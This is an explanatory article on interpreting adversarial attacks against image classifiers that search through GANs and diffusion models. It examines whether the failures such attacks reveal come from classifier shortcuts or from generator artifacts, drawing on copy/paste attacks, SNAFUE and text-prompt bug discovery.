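# Classifier Shortcut or Generator Artifact? Interpreting Attacks That Search Through Image Generators

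## How an attack runs through an image generator, and what its findings may mean

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bee", "fly" or "ambulance". Engineers train it on labelled photographs without specifying which features it should use, and some of the features it learns to use are accidental. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) retells a stock example in which most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so the network may come to treat grass as a sign of "cow" and then fail on a cow at the beach. Grass is then a shortcut, a feature that the classifier uses to recognize a class and that works in real photographs but does not define the class.

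One way to look for shortcuts is to attack the classifier by searching for pictures it gets wrong, then study what they have in common. Some attacks use a second network, an image generator, to make the pictures. For instance, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used such a search in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* to predict that pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee would make a classifier label it "fly". Because every picture in the search comes from the generator, a finding that seems to be about the classifier may owe as much to what the generator draws as to what the classifier has learned.

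### The networks involved

The network under attack is the target classifier, f. Its score for class t on a picture x is f_t(x), a number between 0 and 1.

A generator G turns a list of numbers, the latent z, into a picture G(z). *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) used 64 numbers for handwritten digits and 128 for small colour pictures of churches and towers. Neighbouring latents tend to give similar pictures, and a person can often describe the difference, such as a thicker pen stroke or a sharper roof.

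In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. A discriminator learns to tell photographs from the generator's output, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. After training, the generator can turn any random latent into a new picture. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it gradually over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Many diffusion models do this in a compressed space, where a VAE's decoder turns the final latent into a picture. An attacker who works through a diffusion model can therefore adjust the starting noise, the latents between steps or the numbers that encode the prompt.

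### The search

A classic adversarial attack doesn't use a generator. The attacker changes the pixels of a photograph x too slightly for anyone to notice, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, but the classifier's answer changes. The change usually looks like noise, so people learn little about the classifier from it, but it is small enough that the photograph still shows what it showed before. An attack through a generator makes changes that people can name, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing.

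Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, set out the procedure plainly. The attacker picks a true class and a wrong answer, draws a random latent and lets the generator make a picture of the true class. The classifier scores the picture. The attacker then works out which small change to the latent would raise the score of the wrong answer, makes that change and repeats. In general form the search is

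z* = argmax_z S(f, G(z))

where S, the objective, says how good a picture is for the attacker's purpose. The formula names two networks, but the outcome depends on more than those.

- **The generator G** sets the range of pictures that the search can reach. Song and colleagues point out that with an ideal generator, whose outputs were exactly the legitimate pictures of each class, one could in principle list every mistake a classifier makes. No existing generator is ideal.
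- **The objective S** holds choices that have little to do with the classifier. Song and colleagues added a term that keeps the latent near its random starting point, because otherwise the search might end at the same picture for a class every time. Another term asks a separate classifier whether the true class is still there. Casper and colleagues averaged over many source pictures, distortions and positions, and they penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If their patches look smooth, that is partly the penalty at work.
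- **The optimiser** decides which of many possible answers turns up. Zhao and colleagues needed no gradients. They sampled 5,000 latents close to the original, widened the radius by 0.01 until some sample changed the classifier's answer, and kept the nearest. A two-stage version ran four times as fast with similar results, so the choice need not matter much, but nothing in the formula guarantees that.
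- **The person** looks through the results, decides what they share and gives it a name. This step appears nowhere in the formula, although the sentence that people later quote comes from it.

### The effect of a feature in photographs and in generated pictures

"A traffic light makes the classifier answer fly" is a claim about a difference: the score with the feature, less the score without it. For a feature a and a class t, the natural effect is

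E_nat(a, t) = average over real photographs x of [ f_t(x with a) − f_t(x) ]

and the corresponding quantity for a generated feature is

E_gen(a, t) = average over latents z of [ f_t(G(z with a)) − f_t(G(z)) ].

Here "z with a" means the latent after a change that makes the generator add the feature. The average also depends on which pictures go into it, since an object that misleads a classifier about bees may not mislead it about buses. A search through a generator gives evidence about the second quantity, but a claim that the classifier has a shortcut is about the first. A natural-image check measures the first quantity after a search has found the second. One version that takes little effort is the copy/paste attack, in which the researcher predicts a mistake and then pastes one natural image into another.

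*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) is a precedent for this idea. It defines a concept's effect as the classifier's average output when the concept is forced to be present, minus the average when it is forced to be absent. The effect is defined "under the generative process g", which may be photographing real scenes, running a learned generator or pasting in a fixed cut-out. Strictly, then, a test with a pasted traffic light measures a slightly different effect from a test with a photographed one.

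Goyal and colleagues also show why finding out whether a classifier uses a feature requires changing that feature, not just measuring correlations. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its answer. Yet an explanation method based on correlation gave colour the highest possible importance.

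Researchers rarely know the natural effect beforehand, except when they have trained the network to link a trigger feature to a class. Such a link is called a planted association or trojan.

### Six readings of one finding

This example and its numbers are invented. A searcher runs an attack 200 times through a GAN, looking for pictures of ambulances that a street-photograph classifier labels "taxi", and 40 runs succeed. The searcher picks out the twelve clearest pictures and notices a striped awning behind the vehicle in nine of them. When the GAN regenerates those nine without the awning, the average taxi score drops from 0.61 to 0.04, a generated effect of 0.57. The searcher writes, "A striped awning makes the network take an ambulance for a taxi."

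That sentence may be true. Perhaps the taxis in the training photographs often waited outside hotels. Adding photographed awnings to 100 real photographs of ambulances might then raise the average taxi score from 0.03 to 0.45. This natural effect of 0.42 is smaller than the 0.57 from the nine pictures, as expected, because those were the searcher's best. It is still large, so the awning would be a shortcut.

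Alternatively, photographed awnings may lift the score only to 0.05, while awnings cut from the GAN's pictures and pasted into the same photographs lift it to 0.49. The classifier is then responding only to awnings as this generator draws them, say with stripes of unnaturally even width. An attacker could still print such an awning and use it, but the searcher's sentence is wrong as a description of how the classifier handles streets. The effect would probably disappear in a generator swap, which repeats the search or the test with another generator and the same classifier.

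A hidden motif is harder to notice. Suppose the searcher covers the awning in the nine pictures with a grey rectangle and the taxi score stays at 0.58. Something else in the pictures drives the score, perhaps a faint checked texture on the road that the search strengthened. Regenerating the pictures without the awning lowered the score because it disturbed the texture too. Casper and colleagues ask whether their own patches work through the features people can interpret or "because of hidden motifs". The motif need not be a generator artifact. If real roads sometimes have the same texture, the classifier does have a shortcut, but it is the texture rather than the awning.

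The pictures may also have stopped showing ambulances. If five people look at the nine pictures and agree that seven show a yellow cab, the classifier's answer was reasonable and there is little error to explain. Because of this problem, called label preservation, Song and colleagues had five workers label every picture and used the majority label. Some cases are hard to judge. When Zhao and colleagues tried to move a classifier from "church" to "tower", some of their searches turned a tree into a tower, which makes it unclear whether the classifier was wrong to answer "tower".

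With entanglement, the image still shows an ambulance, but changing one attribute also changes another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attribute being tested. Awnings and yellow vehicles tended to appear together in the GAN's training images, so adding an awning also turns the ambulance yellow. When the color is held constant, the awning's effect falls from 0.57 to 0.06. Goyal and colleagues warn that their own method can have the same problem, because a VAE conditioned on bicycles may also produce cars.

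Finally, the pattern may come from how the searcher selected examples. Awnings appear in 11 of the 40 successes and 43 of the 160 failures, about 27% of each group, because this GAN often draws awnings. On 100 fresh, unselected pairs, the awning adds 0.03 to the score. The drop from 0.61 to 0.04 was real, but the search had pushed those nine latents to an unusually high score, and almost any change to them would have lowered it. Some selection is normal in this work. Casper and colleagues looked through their patches by hand for motifs that resembled natural objects, allowed themselves ten natural patches for most of their attacks, and printed the six source images out of 50 on which the pasted object worked best. Such selection is a fair way to show that a mistake exists, but it gives weaker evidence of how often the mistake happens.

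Several interpretations can be true at once. For example, a natural effect of 0.15 would suggest a modest shortcut that the yellow paint and the selection of striking images had made look larger. A generator artifact is any finding that arises from how the generator draws, samples or links features and that would disappear with a perfect generator. Examples include the evenly striped awning, the yellow paint and the GAN's tendency to draw awnings too often.

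### What the search cannot find

The opposite error is to miss a real shortcut, which leaves no image to examine. Suppose that a roof box on an ambulance raises the taxi score by 0.50 in real photographs, but the GAN never draws roof boxes. The attack will not find this shortcut, however many times it runs.

Generators do have gaps of this kind. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) counted objects in generated and real scenes and found that a GAN for pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. The GAN left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, so the pictures looked fine and viewers could not tell that anything was missing.

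Diffusion models have gaps too. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,000 captioned images with pictures that four diffusion models made from the same captions, and measured how strongly each of 32,000 visual concepts appeared in each set. The models produced some concepts too rarely, including bird feeders and DVD discs, and others too often, including wood-grain backgrounds and palm trees. The profiles of two closely related models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, correlated at 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the two less related models correlated at only 0.41 and 0.46. A second generator can therefore fill some of the first one's gaps. It helps less with concepts that the first one exaggerates. The researchers looked for concepts that only one model exaggerated and found no clear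 example, while all four models drew heavy shadows under animals, so two generators may agree on a feature because both exaggerate it.

### Traces that networks pick up and people miss

Some of the artifact readings assume that generated pictures contain something that a network responds to and a person overlooks. The best evidence for this comes from research on detectors, which are networks built to tell generated pictures from photographs.

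Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied inpainting, in which a diffusion model redraws one region of a photograph. One strong detector classified 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% after they had passed through the diffusion model's encoder and decoder with no new content added. In inpainted pictures, putting real content back into the redrawn region hardly changed the rate (from 89% to 88%), whereas restoring the original pixels everywhere else cut it to 11%. The detector was responding to the decoder's effect on the whole picture. The likely mechanism is that the latent is too small to store the random noise of a camera sensor, so the decoder returns something close to the average of all pictures that fit the latent. Averaging removes noise and leaves weaker fine detail. The encoder and decoder alone accounted for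 97.3% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum.

Unlike a detector, however, the target of an attack is usually not trained to tell real images from generated ones. In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) started with a ResNet-50, the architecture that Casper and colleagues attacked by default, which had been trained to sort ordinary photographs into object classes. They retrained only its last layer to separate real from generated images. It reached an average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 93.8 out of 100 over 13 sets of images. The features a network learns for naming objects therefore already carry information about whether an image is real or generated.

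Some of that information may have nothing to do with generation. After Ricker and colleagues trained a detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated images, compression alone pushed its verdicts towards "real". Nebioglu and colleagues guarded against this by saving all their images in the same way. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) passed training photographs through the VAEs of three diffusion models, trained object classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to between 37% and 38% when the classifiers had only high-frequency detail to use. The VAEs had therefore changed or removed detail that helps a network recognise objects.

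The traces differ between generators. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a generator's fingerprint depends on its weights and sampling procedure, changes with each release, and fades when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, tested detectors built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. The detectors reached a mean average precision of 0.96 on a benchmark made up mostly of GAN pictures, but only 0.42 on the same benchmark when the training pictures came from another family of generators. Some cues are visible to people, though they might not think to mention them. Pictures with higher "synthetic" scores tended to be cleaner, more controlled and more polished.

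How much people miss varies widely. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 participants were right 54% of the time on pictures chosen to be difficult. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised generated pictures in 76% of observations, ranging from 32% to 99% depending on the picture. People and networks also attend to different things. When Poletti and colleagues asked participants to point at signs of generation, the participants who pointed at a person mostly chose the face or hands. The decoder's trace is also somewhat visible to people. In the study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 people identified 63.8% of inpainted pictures, and 56.2% after the original background was restored.

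All this makes the artifact reading possible but doesn't prove it in any given case. A trace that runs through every picture from a generator is present with or without the awning, so it largely cancels in a difference of scores, as Ricker and colleagues note of their own, similar measure. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on real photographs usually label generated pictures correctly, so the trace doesn't usually change the answer. It could still matter in an attack, which searches for the rare latent where everything in the picture, traces included, combines to produce the wrong class. A detector could correctly flag all nine awning pictures as generated without ruling out any of the six readings.

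## Patches made with a GAN and their replacement by photographs of real objects

Casper and colleagues used a GAN to search for patches that make a classifier label photographs of bees "fly". They saw colourful balls in the generated patches and guessed that a traffic light would work too. When they pasted photographs of traffic lights into photographs of bees, the classifier labelled the bees "fly". These pictures contain no generated pixels, so their effect on the classifier can't come from how a GAN renders images. In 2022 Casper and two other colleagues automated the replacement and ran it on thousands of pairs of classes. Most of the photographs had a much weaker effect than the generated patches they replaced, for several possible reasons.

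### How the search makes a patch

The generator was BigGAN, which generates images of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The target classifier, a ResNet-50, was also trained on ImageNet. If two things often appear together in ImageNet, both networks may have learned to associate them.

Casper and colleagues left BigGAN's weights unchanged. They added δ to the activations in one of its inner layers and let the remaining layers turn the result into pixels. This gives the search more freedom than changing the GAN's input would, because altered activations can produce pictures that no ordinary input would. The patch then has the GAN's style but may fall outside its usual range of pictures.

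The patch p covers one sixteenth of a photograph. The search looks for the δ that minimises

L(δ) = average over x, r, l of [ −log f_t(A(x, δ, r, l)) + R(p) ]

Here x is a source photograph, r a random distortion, l a position, and A(x, δ, r, l) the photograph with the distorted patch pasted in. As before, f_t is the classifier's score for the target class. The logarithm penalizes complete failures heavily. A photograph with a target score of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, one with a score of 0.5 adds 0.7, and one with a score of 0.99 adds almost nothing. Making the patch work a little on every photograph therefore lowers the loss more than perfecting it on a few.

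Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had already used this kind of averaging to optimise pixels without a generator. When they printed one patch as a sticker and put it on a table next to a banana, the classifier's prediction changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

Casper and colleagues varied the colours of their patches, blurred them, added noise, rotated them and changed their perspective. A pattern that blur or noise destroys can't lower the average loss much, so the patches' effect probably doesn't depend on the generator's finest traces. A coarser pattern can survive all these distortions, though, and the researchers used only blur and mirror flips for their other kinds of attack. One of these, the region attack, replaces a square block of the generator's inner activations, and the generator then produces the whole picture with this change.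 For another, the generalised patch, the researchers find the tenth of the pixels that such a change altered most, cut out that area whatever its shape, and paste it into other pictures.

The term R(p) keeps the patch from simply becoming a picture of the target class. Its main parts are

R(p) = L_D(p) + H(f′(p)) + log f′_t(p)

L_D is large when the GAN's discriminator classifies the patch as generated. H is the entropy of the scores from a separate classifier f′, and it is large when those scores are spread over many classes. The last term is large when f′ gives the patch a high score for the target class. Minimising all three favours a patch that looks like a photograph of one recognisable object outside the target class. The search determines which object that is. One patch looked like a crane, but the target classifier classified it as a pufferfish.

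For f′, Casper and colleagues used two ResNet-50s trained on adversarial images, because the resulting patches looked easier to interpret. These networks, as well as BigGAN, therefore helped make the crane recognisable. However, the researchers dropped the disguise terms when their aim was to interpret the classifier rather than fool it. The patches that led to the traffic light could therefore look like flies, and R did not reward them for looking real.

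### What the generator contributes

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack, removing the generator, some or all of the disguise terms, or both. They measured realism by how confidently another classifier, Inception-v3, recognised the object in a patch. The full method and a version that lacked only the discriminator term did best, so that term seems to have added little.

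The version without the generator or the disguise terms changed pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had done. It started from a BigGAN image, so some of its patches still looked slightly like an object, but they had finer, busier patterns and less coherent shapes. *One Thing to Fool Them All*, an early version of the study, compared 200 of these pixel patches with 200 patches from the full method. The full method's patches raised the target score more on average, and the separate classifiers identified the objects in them with higher confidence.

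The order of the two methods reversed when the patches were printed. For each method, Casper and colleagues printed the ten strongest of 100 patches and photographed every printed patch next to each of nine household objects, including a banana and a toaster. The mean target score was 0.312 for patches from the generator and 0.474 for pixel patches. The researchers did not run a significance test, because both sets of scores varied widely and each set of 90 photographs showed only ten patches. Still, an attacker evidently doesn't need a generator to fool this classifier. The generator mainly helps people recognize something in the patch that they can name.

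A patch's appearance can mislead the person interpreting it. The pixel patches show that a picture may keep the outline of one object while a pattern laid over it fools the classifier. Brown and colleagues did this deliberately, making patches that looked like tie-dye with a peace sign and kept much of their effect on the classifier.

Casper and colleagues also tried unoptimised pictures of the target class as patches. The mean target score was 0.0024. A classifier that spread its score evenly over 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so pasting a real pufferfish of this size into a random photograph hardly ever produces the answer "pufferfish". Brown and colleagues similarly found that a photograph of a toaster did poorly as a patch compared with their optimised ones. Their explanation is that ImageNet gives each picture one label even when it shows several things, so a classifier learns to pick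 out the most salient item, and an optimised patch can be "much more salient than objects in the real world".

Part of the extra strength may come from the patch's size. When the crane patch fills the whole picture, the classifier labels it "crane", and people agree. But the crane has some of the pattern and colouring of a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch makes the finer, crane-like details less prominent and the pufferfish-like ones more so. People who look through patches for signs of a shortcut always know the target, and Casper and colleagues add that knowing it makes pufferfish features much easier to find in the patch.

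### From a generated patch to a pasted photograph

A person can come up with a plausible explanation for almost any patch, as Casper and colleagues point out about their own. To find out whether a patch worked through its visible object or through a hidden motif, they used the explanation to make a prediction about photographs of real objects.

For the bee, the prediction came from six generated attacks, two of each kind, that made the classifier output "fly". In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, then "fly" with 97% confidence after a traffic light was pasted in. A similar procedure suggested that a blue object would make the classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and this also worked.

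These predictions apply to particular combinations of objects. The patches that turn bees into flies look different from those that turn traffic lights into flies, even though the target is the same. Casper and colleagues also tried to turn traffic lights into flies by pasting photographs of bees into pictures of traffic lights, but they did not claim that it worked, and the 2022 follow-up counted it as a failure. The finding is therefore that a traffic light beside a bee raises the score for "fly", which doesn't show that traffic lights look like flies to this classifier.

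A search without a generator might have missed these associations. Casper and colleagues also made six "class impressions" for each class, optimising pixels directly, without a source photograph, to give that class the highest possible score. The fly pictures contained little that resembled a traffic light, and the African elephant pictures were no bluer than the Indian ones. The pasted photographs count against the idea that BigGAN invented both associations, which the class impressions alone could suggest. A more likely explanation for the lack of traffic lights is that the fly impressions show what is typical of a fly in general, whereas the traffic light matters only when the picture also contains a bee.

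The selection described earlier, with up to ten patches tried and only the best six of 50 photographs shown, weakens this evidence. If a pasted object raised the score by 0.9 on those six and did nothing on the other 44, the six pictures would look just as striking as if the object worked every time, but the natural effect over all 50 would be only 6 × 0.9 / 50, or about 0.11. Trying ten patches also makes a false success more likely. If an unrelated object had a 5% chance of producing six such pictures by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten did so. The real chance was probably lower, because the researchers chose objects that they had seen in the patches. The bee photograph was also an uncertain case to begin with, since 45% of the score already went to classes other than "bee".

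Even selected successes prove that adding a photographed object to some real photographs changes the classifier's answer. The researchers found these photographs by following a prediction from generated pictures. In these cases, the effect of the pasted object isn't a generator artifact.

The classifier may still be responding to something other than the named object. A photograph of a traffic light contains coloured discs, a dark case and straight edges, any of which might be responsible. The original hypothesis was about colourful balls, and a traffic light is only one object that fits it. Pasting also creates hard borders and covers part of the scene. Bees and flies look alike, so a patch that hides their distinguishing parts might raise the score for "fly" whatever it shows. Pasting in a grey square and several unrelated objects of the same size would measure that effect. Showing that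 the shortcut matters in ordinary use would also require photographs of bees near traffic lights.

### SNAFUE: choosing the photographs automatically

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a search that no longer needs a person. Its method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), starts with generated patches and looks for photographs that the classifier responds to in a similar way. The target this time was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50.

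For each pair of a source class and a target class, SNAFUE trains 30 generated patches and keeps the ten strongest. It feeds each of these into the classifier by itself and records the activations in the next-to-last layer, the numbers from which the final layer computes the class scores. It has already done the same for 265,457 candidate pictures, most of them ordinary photographs from ImageNet and a smaller relative of it, along with collections of surfaces and textures. If u is the list of activations for a candidate and v the list for a generated patch, their similarity is

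cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they share no active features. Before comparing them, SNAFUE reduces the weight of activations that differ a lot among the ten generated patches, and it ignores those whose standard deviation exceeds their mean. What remains is closer to what the patches have in common.

SNAFUE then removes every candidate for which the classifier ranks the target class in its top ten. Without this step, the photographs nearest to a patch targeting "fly" might just show flies. SNAFUE takes the 300 most similar of the remaining pictures, pastes each one at random positions into the 50 source photographs, and keeps the ten that raise the target score most. Each pasted picture is 100 by 100 pixels in a 256 by 256 photograph, which is about 15% of the area and more than twice the share that the earlier patches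 covered.

In the 2021 procedure, a person named a feature and then tested it, so a wrong name could make a real association look like a failure. SNAFUE first searches for photographs that the classifier treats as similar to the patch, and a person then looks at ten of them and tries to identify what they have in common. This order matters when a patch works because of a texture that nobody noticed, since the nearest photographs may share that texture rather than the object a person would have named.

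The classifier's mistakes are often easy to explain. Pictures of cats make it label envelopes "carton", and pictures of young children make it label a bicycle built for two "tricycle". Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell attribute both to biases in the training photographs. Other results suggest that the network represents black and white birds much like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs.

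The photographs sometimes leave it unclear which feature mattered. For an attack that made the classifier mistake one brown dog breed, the redbone, for another, the vizsla, the photographs shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which might have caused the error. The researchers also tried to automate the naming of shared features by having one model caption the photographs and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children, but ChatGPT found no common theme for the parallel lines.

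### How often the photographs worked

The researchers first repeated all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from the 2021 study, and six came from methods that visualise a network's features or describe its neurons, with no GAN search. SNAFUE found working photographs for all nine, and in most cases they showed features similar to those in the original attacks. Methods with and without a GAN therefore led to many of the same associations, which makes it less likely that those associations came from BigGAN. The selection in the 2021 study is also less worrying, because SNAFUE scores its photographs on all the source pictures. But other people had already published all nine attacks as successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often generated patches lead to real associations.

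A broader search took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes that the classifier most often confused with it as targets, giving 5,000 attacks and 50,000 selected photographs. The researchers defined a patch's success rate as the share of source photographs that the classifier labels as the target with the patch, minus the share it labels that way without the patch. In the counts below, a patch worked if this rate was at least 50%.

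As a useful control, they cut patches from the centre of real photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion, keeping one in 30. These patches show the target class itself, so they don't really fool the classifier. The control measures how often the classifier goes by a pasted picture rather than the rest of the scene.

| Classes | Generated patches | Selected photographs that worked | Screened cut-outs of the target class that worked |
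|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Generally highly successful | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) | 10.4% |
| Dissimilar | Usually worked on more than half the source photographs | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | Not reported |

For similar classes, the selected photographs worked about two thirds as often as pictures of the target itself. That is a high rate, given that SNAFUE had removed anything the classifier might label as the target. The 6.9% success rate is weak evidence that most associations from generated patches fail in photographs, because nearly nine in ten pictures of the target, used as a control, fail the same test.

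The filter missed some pictures of things similar to the target. In one attack, SNAFUE got the classifier to label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in photographs of African elephants. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell list this as a type of failure, since confusing one kind of elephant with another reveals no surprising shortcut.

Screening also raises the scores, because the researchers used the same 50 photographs to choose the best ten patches and to score them. A patch that happened to suit those photographs would look better than it was. Among the best patches from each attack, 963 of 5,000 worked. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch changed the classifier's answer to the target on at least one photograph. This was easy to achieve, because ten patches and 50 photographs gave each pair 500 chances, and the researchers had picked classes that the classifier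 already confused.

These results also don't show how much the generated patches helped. In a test on 100 random pairs of classes, the final photographs worked about equally well whether SNAFUE started with four generated patches or 64, but they worked better when it screened more photographs. The generated patches may have been largely redundant, so that a few were enough to find the right kind of picture. Or much of the success may have come from trying 300 photographs and keeping ten. Screening 300 randomly chosen photographs in the same way would separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report this.

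*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) did include a comparison of this kind in a later attack on CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. It used the effects of individual neurons to predict which unrelated objects would push the network toward a wrong class, then generated pictures containing those objects. The comparisons used random words, words similar to the class names and a simpler measure of the neurons' effects. For pictures of ships that the network should label "truck", the method produced 5.7 successful pictures on average and the comparisons produced none. The search did not optimise the pictures against the network, so it could not strengthen a hidden motif in them. The generator may still have drawn the objects in an unusual way, but the comparisons show that the choice of object mattered.

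### Why photographs fail where generated patches work

The gap between generated patches and the photographs that replaced them was largest when the source and target classes were dissimilar. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell were interested in vehicles that fail to detect pedestrians, so they used ten kinds of clothing as sources, such as aprons and jeans, and ten traffic-related classes as targets, such as fire engines and street signs. Each source was paired with each target, making 100 pairs. The generated patches usually worked on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 replacements did. Still, 54% of the replacements changed the answer to the target on at least one source photograph, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a replacement.

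If hidden motifs explain the gap, a patch for "fire engine" might show a recognisable object while some other pattern causes the misclassification. Both the pixel patches and Brown and colleagues' disguised ones show that this can happen. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) later tried the generated patches and SNAFUE on networks with planted associations, and they repeat the warning that only further tests can rule it out. Training with blur and noise makes a very fine motif unlikely. So does printing, although the printed patches came from the 2021 study and involved a different classifier.

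Transfer between networks gives weaker evidence. In the 2021 study, Casper and colleagues trained 64 patches and 64 generalised patches against seven networks together and tested them on a ResNet-50 they had not used in the search. Many failed, but a sizable fraction reached a mean target score above 0.1. The patches that transferred can't depend on a motif that works on only one network, but they could depend on one that works on many ImageNet classifiers.

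Drawing is another way to remove hidden detail. *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) describes attacks that still fool a classifier when a person draws them by hand. People copy the strokes they can see and lose any fine texture, so an attack that still works after copying probably works through its visible shape. A photorealistic patch would be hard to copy this way, but a similar test could use simplified drawings of its main object, made by people who don't know the target.

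Another possible explanation is exaggeration, which doesn't require a hidden pattern. For example, the classifier may associate a certain shade of red with fire engines, and the search may find a patch that is redder and more uniform than any real object. A photograph of a red jacket would then move the target score in the same direction, but not far enough to change the classifier's answer. E_gen and E_nat would have the same sign but very different sizes. The average change in the target score would show this, particularly when compared with the change from unrelated photographs, but counting only the patches that change the answer on half the photographs would not.

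The test also favours the generated patches for a reason unrelated to what they show. The search trained them under random positions and sizes, so they were adapted to the test conditions, while the photographs were not. SNAFUE also compares patches as full pictures but tests them as small insertions. If size affects the classifier's response, as it seems to for the crane, SNAFUE may match a patch to photographs that resemble it at full size but lack the features that matter when it is small.

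The right photograph may also have been missing. SNAFUE can't find a feature that its candidates don't contain, as Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell note. Most of the 265,457 candidate pictures show ordinary objects, and an association may depend on an unusual view or an odd combination. The filter that protects against trivial successes may also remove some of the strongest real associations. If the classifier uses ladders as a sign of fire engines, it might well rank "fire engine" among its ten most likely answers for a photograph of a ladder, and SNAFUE would then throw out the picture that would confirm the shortcut.

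Finally, the check may have too little statistical power, meaning that it could miss a real association even when the right photograph is present. The 0.0024 baseline is the best reason to take this possibility seriously. If a photograph of the target class hardly moves the score, a photograph of something merely associated with that class will probably do no better. Target scores can't be negative, so an average of 0.0024 means that at most one picture in a hundred could have reached a mean score of 0.24.

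The baseline doesn't apply exactly to SNAFUE, because it comes from a larger network and from unscreened patches less than half the size. Screening could matter considerably. If just one picture in a hundred were strong, the best ten of 300 would include most of the strong ones. For similar classes, the 10.4% control is a better guide because it already includes the effects of size and screening.

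These figures can be used to estimate roughly how strong the evidence from each result is. Let π be the chance that a selected photograph works when the association is real, and α the chance that it works when the association is not real. A success multiplies the odds that the association is real by π/α, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − π)/(1 − α). Suppose that π is 0.104, the rate for pictures of the target class, and that α is 0.01, a guess, since nobody reports the rate for randomly chosen photographs. A success then makes the odds about ten times as high, while a failure lowers them by about 9%. Ten independent failures would lower them by about 63%, but the ten photographs for one attack resemble each other and go into the same source pictures, so together they provide weaker evidence than that.

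If α were as high as 0.05, a success would only about double the odds, so the missing comparison with random photographs matters for successes as much as for failures. It would measure how often pasting and screening produce a success without any real association.

For the dissimilar classes, π is unknown. If screened cut-outs of fire engines and street signs had worked 0.2% of the time, two successes in 1,000 would be normal, and the single success SNAFUE found would be almost no evidence against the associations in the generated patches. If the cut-outs had worked 10% of the time, about 100 successes in 1,000 would be normal for pictures of the target itself. A single success would then be good evidence that the generated patches owed their strength to something the selected photographs lacked, whether a hidden motif, an exaggerated feature or an object missing from the candidates. Testing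 the cut-outs on the clothing photographs would show which case is closer to the truth.

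## Classifier failures found with a text-to-image model and checked on other generators and photographs

A patch search ends with a picture that a person or a program must then match to photographs, whereas a search through text prompts ends with a sentence, such as "it is on a flower". Researchers can easily check the failure on another generator by giving it that sentence, and on photographs by typing the sentence into an image search engine. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022, revised 2023) reports both checks for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Nearly all the checks gave results in the same direction, but the main ones used only 30 images per prompt, and several of the results are too small to mean much individually.

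### From misclassified pictures to a caption

The generator was Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. The search has five steps.

1. Imagen draws many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
2. The researchers sort the misclassified pictures by the wrong answer and group similar ones together.
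3. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the pictures in a few short sentences. Every caption has to start with the plain prompt, so it always names the true class.
4. Imagen draws new pictures from the caption, and the researchers compare the failure rate on these with the baseline.
5. They test the sentences of a promising caption one at a time and try dropping adjectives, such as "yellow" in "it is on a yellow flower".

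A classifier's response counts as a failure only if its three highest-scoring answers include neither the true class nor a close relative of it in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Mistaking a fly for a similar insect therefore may not count.

For a true class y and a wrong answer t, the aim is to find an added sentence c for which

P(f answers t | prompt y + c) > P(f answers t | prompt y)

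The difference between the two sides is a version of E_gen that counts wrong answers instead of averaging scores.

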